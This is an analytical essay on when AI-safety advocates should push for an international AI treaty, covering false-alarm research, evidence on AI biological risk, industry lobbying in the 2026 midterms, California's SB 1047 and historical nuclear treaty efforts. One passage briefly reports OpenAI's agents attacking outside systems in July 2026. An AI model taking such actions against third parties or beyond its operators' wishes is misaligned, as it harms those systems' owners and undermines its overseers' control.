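Salting cost a fifth as much as the penalty for leaving a freeze untreated, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of a freeze reached 20 per cent. An adviser who followed this policy exactly gave a false alarm nearly two-thirds of the time. An advocate can therefore be right to call for precautions against a danger that probably will not happen, and still have a record that looks poor.

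The experiment also tested a remedy, which was to show some participants the probability of a freeze next to the advice. With the 20 per cent rule, this raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. Warning less often, by moving from the 20 to the 30 per cent rule without showing probabilities, made no significant difference. But stating the odds can discourage precautions against unlikely events. In an earlier version of the task, LeClerc found that people who saw probabilities of about 17 to 23 per cent salted less than people who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice.

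Survey results are more mixed. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) compared the answers of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States with their counties' tornado-warning records. About 30 per cent lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found instead that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less and were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. The study counted both false alarms and missed tornadoes as inaccuracies.

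Data on real casualties should probably count for more than what people say they would do, so some effect seems likely. But the surveys suggest that people do not accurately track how many warnings come true. If officials are similar, an advocate's credibility depends less on her actual record than on what officials believe it to be, which her opponents can influence.

### A warning about something that has never happened

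Weather forecasters warn about the same kind of event repeatedly, and the public soon learns whether each warning was right. AI advocates warn about something unprecedented, usually without a date. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, point out that apocalyptic forecasts have no prior history and that people only ever observe their failure. Someone who forecasts human extinction can lose credibility as years pass without a disaster, but unless smaller disasters come first, she cannot gain it by being right, because nobody would be left to trust her.

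A failed earthquake prediction is probably closer to the AI case than a tornado warning, because it concerns a single rare event on a stated date. Atwood and Major (1998) surveyed the same people more than once around the time of one such prediction, according to the abstract reprinted in Mileti, Bandy and colleagues (2006), *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication on Warnings for Public Protective Actions*. Afterwards, 46.7 per cent said they would give the next prediction less attention, and 16.7 per cent said they would give it more. The mass media had contributed substantially to this reaction but were not blamed for it. That fits Leicht's concern that advocates suffer the consequences of what journalists leave out.

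People may also say they will ignore a warning and then act on it. Mileti and colleagues cite Earl Baker's 1991 review of surveys after at least 12 hurricanes, which found that the great majority of people who evacuated unnecessarily would still leave in later threats. But these residents were obeying officials, and they lost a few days by leaving. A politician who restricted a whole industry over a danger that did not appear would lose far more, and could easily stop listening to the advocate who persuaded her. Weather research may therefore understate how much credibility an AI advocate loses if politicians act on her warning, and overstate it if they only listen politely.

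The advice to state the odds is also harder to follow. LeClerc suggests describing a rare event by how much more likely it is than usual, as doctors do when they say smoking makes lung cancer several times more likely. But a catastrophe that has never happened has no usual rate. Hedged warnings also reach fewer people. Rode and Fischbeck found that catastrophic climate forecasts had a smaller online presence if they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than others did. An AI campaigner who says her estimate is a guess will keep her credibility for longer but reach fewer people.

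### Warnings about AI and pathogens

Leicht gives one example from AI policy. Advocates talked about AI helping people make dangerous pathogens because it made the risk tangible to policymakers. Some decision-makers came to see this danger as much more urgent than the facts justified. When evidence suggested that current AI systems posed limited biological risk, the advocates who had emphasised that risk lost credibility.

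Experiments available when he wrote, in December 2024, did point that way. In January 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, reported that teams planning a simulated biological attack did about as well with the internet alone as with both the internet and an AI model. The same month, OpenAI tested 100 people on biological knowledge and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a mild advantage, which was not statistically significant.

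But some warnings were about a later date. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems expected in two to three years carried a substantial risk of helping many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. His warning concerned mid-2025 to mid-2026, so an official who dismissed it in 2024 was treating it as a claim about the models available then.

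The evidence since then is mixed. In April 2025 the research group SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent on a test of practical virology, compared with an average of 22 per cent for expert virologists. The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. In July OpenAI took similar steps with its ChatGPT agent. Both companies called these measures precautionary.

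Laboratory evidence has been less alarming. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the others completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and so few people completed the core tasks that the study could have detected only a very large effect. The models it tested are also more than a year old.

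Developers now treat a danger that looked exaggerated in 2024 as one they cannot rule out, which partly vindicates the people who raised it. Sceptics can reply that nobody is known to have carried out such an attack and that a company may benefit from making its product sound powerful. There is less evidence on whether the early warnings damaged anyone's standing. Leicht names no official who stopped listening and no organisation that lost access.

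Surveys cannot settle the matter either, because none appears to have tracked over time how much the public or officials trust the people who warn of AI catastrophe. Pew Research Center asks Americans about scientists in general, and the share with at least a fair amount of confidence in them fell from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in late 2023. That fall came during and after the pandemic and isn't evidence about AI. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, but most AI scientists are not treaty advocates. Someone could copy the earthquake study by asking the same legislative aides about named organisations every year, including the year after a well-known forecast expires.

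### What silence costs

Failing to warn of an event can also reduce trust. The survey by Ripberger and colleagues linked missed events to lower trust in the Weather Service, and in the road-salting experiment people followed the advice least when it missed the most freezes. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in July 2026, an advocate who had warned for years about AI systems acting against their operators could at least remind officials of those warnings, which an advocate who had said nothing could not do.

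Climate scientists have argued over a similar choice. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, lists reasons why writing about worst cases is so controversial. The reasons include the credibility problem of telling which worst cases are plausible and the reticence problem of whether scientists censor themselves.

An advocate who hides her real view also risks losing trust when she reveals it. If she asks only for incident reports for three years and then calls for a halt after an accident, legislators may wonder whether she wanted the halt all along and what else she is hiding. Anthony Fauci, then the US government's leading infectious disease expert, faced a similar problem. In December 2020 he told the *New York Times* that he had raised his public estimate of how many people needed vaccinating partly because polls showed the public was readier to hear it. His critics have quoted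 this ever since. It is hard to say how much trust he lost as a result, because he was already being criticized for other reasons, but an advocate who waits for the right moment to mention a treaty would be open to the same accusation.

Leicht would have preferred to use the first policy window, after ChatGPT's release, to build AI safety institutes. He argues that recommendations from established government bodies will be very influential once the risks are more concrete. The credibility would then belong to an institution rather than to campaigners, but a government can change an institution, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name. Leicht also concedes that his argument for better timing is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller incidents beforehand. In that case, advocates who saved their credibility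 for a clearer danger might never get to use it.

### Whether to open with extinction

Advocates who agree that they should speak early still disagree about which harm to mention first. Some think extinction sounds so remote that mentioning it makes people doubt the speaker or lose interest. In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored lowest at 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of readers who would act, but the ranking counts against a mass campaign about extinction.

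Soares and ControlAI recommend naming extinction risk at the start, and between a third and a half of the British politicians ControlAI briefed signed its statement. That result is compatible with a weaker response from the public. A politician in a 45-minute meeting can ask questions and see which scientists share the concern, and signing is a small step for her. A member of the public who reads a short text on extinction has no obvious next step, whereas someone worried about a local data centre can go to a planning meeting.

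Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. However, the experiments did not measure trust in the person giving the warning.

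Leicht's pathogen example complicates the case for opening with a risk more tangible than extinction. Advocates emphasised pathogens because policymakers could picture them, but researchers could then test the claim within a year or two and report that it looked weak. Nobody can test a warning of extinction that way, so although it may sound less believable at first, it is also less likely to be publicly discredited before negotiations start.

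García Martínez relied on the names of scientists and company heads to make the extinction risk believable to the politicians she briefed. If several quiet years follow, the scientists will therefore lose some credibility too, and governments would need them as advisers on a treaty.

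## When early proposals provoke organized opposition and party division

Advocates can keep their credibility and still lose ground, because a proposal can also strengthen its opponents. General worry about AI threatens nobody's income, but a draft treaty that caps training runs shows every large developer what it would lose. Developers and their investors then have a reason to hire lobbyists, find allies and buy advertisements. A party or government takes a public position, either because this coalition asked for it or because a rival party has taken the opposite one. Changing sides is then embarrassing because officials have given speeches and donors have paid for a particular result.

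Leicht points out that rules against future dangers are especially easy to organize against. Companies would face paperwork and reporting duties immediately, while nobody's life would noticeably improve in the near term. The people who stand to lose therefore know it long before the people who stand to gain.

Some of this opposition would exist without any call for a treaty, because companies lobby against regulation they expect to cost them money. Cryptocurrency is a useful comparison because there is no movement for a global treaty to stop it. Yet the crypto industry's super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, spent $166 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The two main AI networks together spent about $117 million. Rich industries that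 face regulation seem to spend heavily on politics even when nobody is trying to halt them.

Researchers can also check whether opponents organized before or after a proposal, and whether their arguments mention it. Both checks are weak, since opponents may plan in private for months and will cite whatever helps their case.

### What a government's opposition does to support for a treaty

In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans these weapons outright. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the US government has tried to discredit it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested how well such attempts work on Americans, most of whom favour disarmament.

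An August 2019 survey divided 1,219 people into five groups of about 240. One group saw no message against the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Three groups each read a different reason the government gave for opposing it: that the United States needs nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers, that the treaty undermines the older non-proliferation treaty, or that its enforcement and verification are weak. The fifth group was told about the opinions of a social group instead of the government's.

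| Message | Fall in support for joining the treaty, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement and verification | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| Protection against nuclear powers | 17.0 | 4.5 |
| Social group's opinion | 10.4 | 4.5 |
| Harm to the non-proliferation treaty | 8.4 | 4.4 |

The figures come from *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, in which Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reran the analysis on the original data and found no errors that undermined it. An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, so the last result is borderline, though the two largest are not. Without a message, 58 per cent of men and 72 per cent of women supported joining, or about 65 per cent overall if the sample was evenly split. Either of the two strongest messages would have brought overall support below half.

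The messages led people to withdraw their support from the treaty but had little effect on their opposition to nuclear weapons themselves. If AI is similar, a government could weaken support for a treaty without persuading anybody that AI is safe. Democrats responded most to the argument about enforcement, and Republicans to the one about security. An opponent of an AI treaty could make both arguments at once by saying that China would cheat.

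Daarstad and colleagues also found that women's support dropped more than men's, falling by 18 to 28 points depending on the message. The original researchers welcomed this result in their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), but noted that they had not planned the comparison in advance. They also wondered whether the effects would be different after Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine.

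The experiment probably overstates what a real government can do, because none of the messages included an answer from the treaty's supporters. It also does not test what would happen if advocates waited. A government that dislikes a treaty can make the same arguments whenever somebody proposes it. Waiting protects public support only if the government changes its mind, or if the danger becomes so obvious that the government's arguments no longer persuade people.

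### Party labels on unfamiliar issues

People who know little about an issue often take their position from their party. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which American students judged either a generous or a strict welfare plan. Without further information, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told students which party's legislators supported the plan, they followed their party almost regardless of the plan's contents, and most denied that the party's position had influenced them.

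Party labels affect how people judge even exact economic figures. Roush and Sood (2026) showed Americans small falls in unemployment and inflation, and mentioned either President Obama or a Republican Congress. People rated the same figures about 5 to 10 points lower on a 100-point scale when the question mentioned the opposing party. Roush and Sood could not tell whether people saw the economy differently or just gave the answer that favoured their side. People have much less to go on when judging an AI treaty than an unemployment rate, so party labels may matter more.

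However, the political scientist John Bullock found in 2011 that Americans who received a detailed description of a policy relied on it at least as much as on their party's position. A detailed draft treaty may therefore make voters somewhat less reliant on party positions, although most would never read it.

If party labels work this way, the first party to adopt an unfamiliar issue also signals to the other party's voters that they should oppose it. Some AI safety advocates think this happened under President Biden, who signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In their view, advocates took technical proposals to whoever held power, the administration adopted some of them, and that alone turned Republicans against a subject they had held no firm view on. The Republicans' 2024 platform promised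 to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office.

But Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, so he may have objected more to Biden having signed them than to their contents. Other advocates reply that Republican opposition was broad but weak, and that many congressional staff were waiting to learn the new administration's position.

Biden's order was also modest. It required companies to report tests but did not stop anyone from building anything. If Republicans opposed it because of who supported it rather than what it demanded, advocates could avoid the same reaction by finding sponsors in both parties before announcing a proposal, whether for a treaty or a reporting rule. A proposal backed by Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley might then provoke less partisan opposition than a sensible one from a single party, even if moderates found the odd alliance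 hard to take seriously.

### SB 1047 and its two readings

SB 1047, the California bill that Soares uses as an example, would have required more than annual reports. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, protect whistleblowers, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused such a catastrophe.

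OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Opponents argued that it would drive companies out of California, that AI regulation should be left to the federal government, and that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be held liable for what others did with them. Some claimed that programmers could go to prison, but the early version allowed prison only for people who knowingly lied to the state about safety, and legislators removed that penalty in August. They also dropped a planned regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but most opponents did not change their position.

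Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, so it could miss small but dangerous models and give the public a false sense of security. The fight was not mainly between parties, since Newsom is a Democrat and others in his party, including Nancy Pelosi, had already opposed the bill.

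Leicht thinks ambitious advocates provoked this opposition and left others to deal with it. Writing two months after the veto, he expected the critics, from academics who favour open models to smaller companies, to return as soon as California or Congress tried again. He expected them to be more effective because they now knew one another and which attacks worked. He also thought the bill's allies would cause trouble, because opponents could portray supporters such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as wanting only to slow AI down for their own benefit. He accepts, though, that the bill had sincere supporters across the political spectrum.

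Other advocates draw the opposite lesson from the same events. The bill covered only the largest developers and mostly required things they claimed to be doing already, yet it met full opposition. These advocates argue that they gain nothing by asking for little if companies fight a light bill as hard as they would fight a moratorium, and that they should work instead to make a pause politically possible.

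Both sides can cite the opponents' decision to keep fighting after the concessions. For Leicht it shows how long opposition lasts once provoked, and for the others it shows that no concession would have been enough. In September 2025 Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It contained no audit or shutdown requirement. The success of this more modest request counts against the claim that no concession would have been enough. The opposition left over from SB 1047 failed to stop the bill, which counts against Leicht's reading.

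The veto may even have helped. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would seek advice from a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had criticized the bill. Wiener drew on their report for the new bill, and the group might not have existed without SB 1047. But California is one state with a large Democratic majority, and opponents who lost there could still ask Congress to override the result.

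### Industry money in the 2026 midterms

The opposition did come back with more money, as Leicht expected. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light national rules in place of state laws, launched in August 2025. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stricter safeguards.

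Some of the reported sums are hard to compare. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future said its network, including nonprofit groups, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Official filings for the super PAC and its affiliates showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). A tracker that Stan cites counted $79 million of AI super PAC spending on 68 congressional seats, but the networks report higher totals.

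| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th District primary | About $8 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

The table uses NDTV Profit's figures. Leading the Future's high success rate means little, because many of its candidates had safe seats. In March, all three candidates it supported in Republican primaries won, each with at least $500,000 of its money, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). By July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

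Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law that requires large developers to have safety plans and report incidents. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on all primaries, more than a quarter of it against him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. He lost in June. This supports the claim that modest requests don't protect advocates from industry opposition, because the industry's most expensive fight was with a legislator who co-wrote a reporting law. Legislators elsewhere will have noticed. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money removed one advocate of regulation without replacing him with an opponent.

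The race also mobilized AI safety advocates, and Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the super PACs changing tactics because both parties' voters had turned against them.

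The largest spending by an AI network in a competitive general election was in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network supported them, so these results are a poor guide to how voters would judge an AI treaty.

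The networks' main fights were over state laws and national standards, not a treaty or a pause, and they would probably have happened even if nobody had ever proposed halting AI. The networks' money can still affect a treaty later. NDTV Profit notes that a determined opponent can block or dilute federal legislation much more easily than supporters can pass it. A network that has built relationships with 41 members of Congress will be in a good position to do that.

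### Attempts to override state laws

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would put the smaller measures most at risk. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November.

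Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that after the order, Colorado faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI and replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. It also reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the industry asked him to veto it.

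Some of the industry opposition would exist even if no one had called for a pause or warned of extinction. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objects that companies cannot follow so many different state rules. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

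The industry's allies also made an ambitious demand that failed, which gives some evidence about what happens after such a failure. They first sought to preempt state AI laws for ten years. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed three years, and a safety group still criticized it for doing too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November one of its two authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed keeping stricter state laws and preempting only weaker ones. The large demand does not seem to have made the smaller one easier to win. But public opinion was moving against the industry throughout, and a demand that started out popular might have done better.

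### Vance in Paris and Trump at the UN

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the other governments, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." He also argued that when large companies ask for safety rules, governments should ask who would benefit. Leicht had described this suspicion two months earlier, writing that opponents were portraying safety tests as a way for leading companies to shut out smaller rivals.

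Vance's speech may have been a reaction to the earlier safety summit at Bletchley Park, but other causes are at least as likely. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense that countries were racing one another. France had also named the meeting where Vance spoke the AI Action Summit before Trump took office, so the subject was already changing.

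Trump's rejection is more closely tied to a proposal. The declaration in which more than 20 countries called for binding oversight came out just before the UN General Assembly met in September 2026. Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He added that the people warning about AI were the same people who had warned about global warming. The comparison is a strong party cue for Republican voters, because climate change is one of the issues that most divide the parties.

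Trump probably held his opinion before the declaration, which gave him an occasion to state it. He had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and he had repealed Biden's AI order long before the declaration. Without it, he might have said less about AI that week. The backlash in this case would be his public commitment to that opinion, which makes it more awkward for him to change his mind later.

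Trump's commitment is narrower than it sounds. The next day Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Security Council that sovereign nations should regulate on behalf of their own people and that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future, MeriTalk reports. That position leaves room for domestic law and for agreements between two governments, and the administration soon signed a voluntary accord with AI companies and agreed on a hotline with China. A treaty that did not create a new international agency would conflict less with what Trump and Kratsios have said.

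### Whether positions have hardened

Research on foreign policy suggests that leaders can survive the embarrassment of reversing a position. In survey experiments, Americans disapprove of a president who makes a threat and then backs down, but in 2012 Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that they judge him less harshly if he explains that new information changed his mind. An accident involving AI would give a president such an explanation. However, these experiments concerned military threats, and if a president has called a treaty a globalist scheme, his supporters may care more about the principle than about new information.

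Plenty of Republicans have moved already, or never settled in the first place:

- Every Republican senator but one voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws.
- Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, came out in favour of state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him, as NDTV Profit reports.
- Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, withdrew an AI safety bill earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. He objects to even a short federal override because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.
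- Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety that has more than two dozen members, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support emerging in both parties for ideas ranging from compulsory shutdown switches to bans on superintelligence. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, had already noticed a broader willingness to regulate in September. This shows that Biden's order did not permanently settle Republicans' view of AI regulation, though it does not show that they would accept a treaty.

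Companies have changed their positions even more often. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and his company, OpenAI, opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In September 2026, he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei went to the UN to ask for oversight while Trump was rejecting it (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). A company risks little by asking for rules when the most important government has just refused them, and OpenAI's president was funding the campaign for lighter rules that same year. Even so, the requests mean that opponents can no longer say only people outside the industry want limits.

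The parties may also divide in a new way, with Democrats as the party of AI regulation. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe Democrats across the country winning by running against the industry. One of them, William Lawrence of Michigan, had called for a pause on AI development, so that position did not prevent a win, at least in a good year for his party. Trahan may now advance a stronger version of her bill without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Lau and colleagues note that the new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors.

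A treaty needs more Republican votes than a bill does. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, so they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires. Ratifying a treaty takes 67 votes if every senator is present, so they would need at least 11 Republicans. Until January 2029, Trump also decides whether the Senate receives a treaty. Democratic candidates gained seats by attacking the AI industry, which Republicans had defended, and the more the parties divide over it, the harder it will be to find those 11 votes.

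## What became of earlier treaty proposals that failed at first

Governments have abandoned firm refusals before. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, but in 1957 it became a founding member of an international atomic energy agency. In 1956 President Eisenhower dismissed a halt to hydrogen bomb tests, but in 1963 his successor's government signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. These reversals offer some encouragement to people proposing an AI treaty now, but they don't show that the failed proposals helped bring about the later agreements. That would require evidence that something survived the failure, such as a text, trained negotiators or a change in public opinion, and a reason to think it made a difference.

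### The Baruch Plan of 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, offered on certain conditions to give up the atomic bombs that only the United States then had. Williams (2005) calls the plan revolutionary but notes that it failed.

Officials and scientists had been discussing international control for two years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins with the physicist Niels Bohr, who urged President Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed establishing control in stages. States would first share basic science, then accept inspections, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson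 and David Lilienthal published the most detailed proposal, which J. Robert Oppenheimer had helped to write.

The committee assumed that inspections alone could never control atomic energy. It wanted a UN authority to own the world's supply of nuclear raw materials and carry out every activity with a military use. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would have a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

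Baruch made the plan harsher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. His version also returned mining and refining to private industry. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would reveal little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have withdrawn in the early stages having given up almost nothing.

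Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, domestic courts would punish violators, and the veto would stay. Each government asked the other to take the first big risk. In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

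Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and were in conflict around the world. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet Union also valued the talks mainly for publicity and for what it could learn about the American programme. The plan is therefore a poor model for what happens when a government sincerely proposes a treaty too early.

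It also did little to start the arms race. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and both countries kept working throughout the talks. The damage was narrower, in that American diplomats spent nine years defending a text their own government no longer expected anyone to accept, while Soviet diplomats called for a simple ban that Washington would never sign. A version of the plan remained the official American position until September 1955, when the US negotiator Harold Stassen put all earlier American disarmament proposals on hold.

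### From the Baruch Plan to nuclear inspections

According to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952, and a "much weaker" International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. That order is correct, but it doesn't show whether the first body contributed anything to the second.

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would pass it on to other countries for peaceful use. The authority in the Acheson-Lilienthal report would also have handed out nuclear fuel, but it would have owned the world's mines and run its dangerous plants as well. Eisenhower's agency would leave those to states and check that nobody diverted material to weapons. The IAEA, which grew out of his proposal, depends on these checks, a method that the 1946 committee had judged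 inadequate.

Changed circumstances explain the 1957 agreement to create the International Atomic Energy Agency better than the Baruch Plan does. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949, so it could join an agency without accepting an American monopoly. Nuclear technology was also spreading to other countries, and neither superpower wanted those countries to have nuclear weapons. Soviet diplomats still resisted strong inspections until around 1963, when they began to support them. The non-proliferation treaty of 1968 then made inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons, 22 years after Baruch's speech.

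Some of the ideas from 1946 returned much later. In 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed putting uranium enrichment and plutonium separation, the steps that produce bomb material, under multilateral control. Governments did not accept this, but in 2019 the agency opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan to give countries less reason to enrich their own uranium. Around the time of the first US-Soviet strategic arms agreements in 1972, the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on National Security's *The Baruch Plan* examined why the 1946 plan had failed, in the hope of helping the next round of talks. A failed proposal can stay useful for a long time as a record of mistakes, although negotiators can find mistakes to study without proposing a treaty prematurely.

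The years before June 1946 are better evidence for early preparation than the years after. The United States formally offered to give up the atomic bomb ten months after first dropping it, and it could move that fast partly because Bohr, Bush and others had already worked out the main ideas in private memoranda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. They also say AI may differ because private companies develop it, its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city, and it is harder for other countries to monitor.

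### The campaign against nuclear testing

The link between early refusal and later agreement is much clearer for the test ban. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, and one of them died that September. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. None of the nuclear powers took up the idea, and American officials who considered it that spring decided that a halt would not serve the United States.

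Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, then made testing an election issue. He proposed in April 1956 that the United States stop testing hydrogen bombs, and he raised the idea again in the autumn. Vice President Richard Nixon called the proposal "catastrophic nonsense". In October the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower praising the views of certain prominent Americans, and Stevenson had to explain why Moscow agreed with him.

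Stevenson lost by 57 per cent to 42, about two points below the 44 per cent he had won against the same opponent four years earlier. In the last two weeks of the campaign, Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising and Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt. Voters tend to favour a sitting president, and a former general, at such a moment. The test-ban proposal may have lost Stevenson some votes, but it can't have been the reason he lost the election.

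The idea of halting nuclear tests survived Stevenson's defeat. In 1957 Gallup found that 63 per cent of Americans would support a halt if every country, including the Soviet Union, agreed to one. Earlier polls had asked different questions, so we can't tell how much of that support was new or how much Stevenson created. Albert Schweitzer and the chemist Linus Pauling also campaigned against testing that year, and activists founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE).

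In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced a halt to testing. Scientists from both blocs then agreed in Geneva on a possible system for detecting explosions, and in August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests. A moratorium began that autumn without a treaty. It lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the next month it set off the largest bomb ever exploded.

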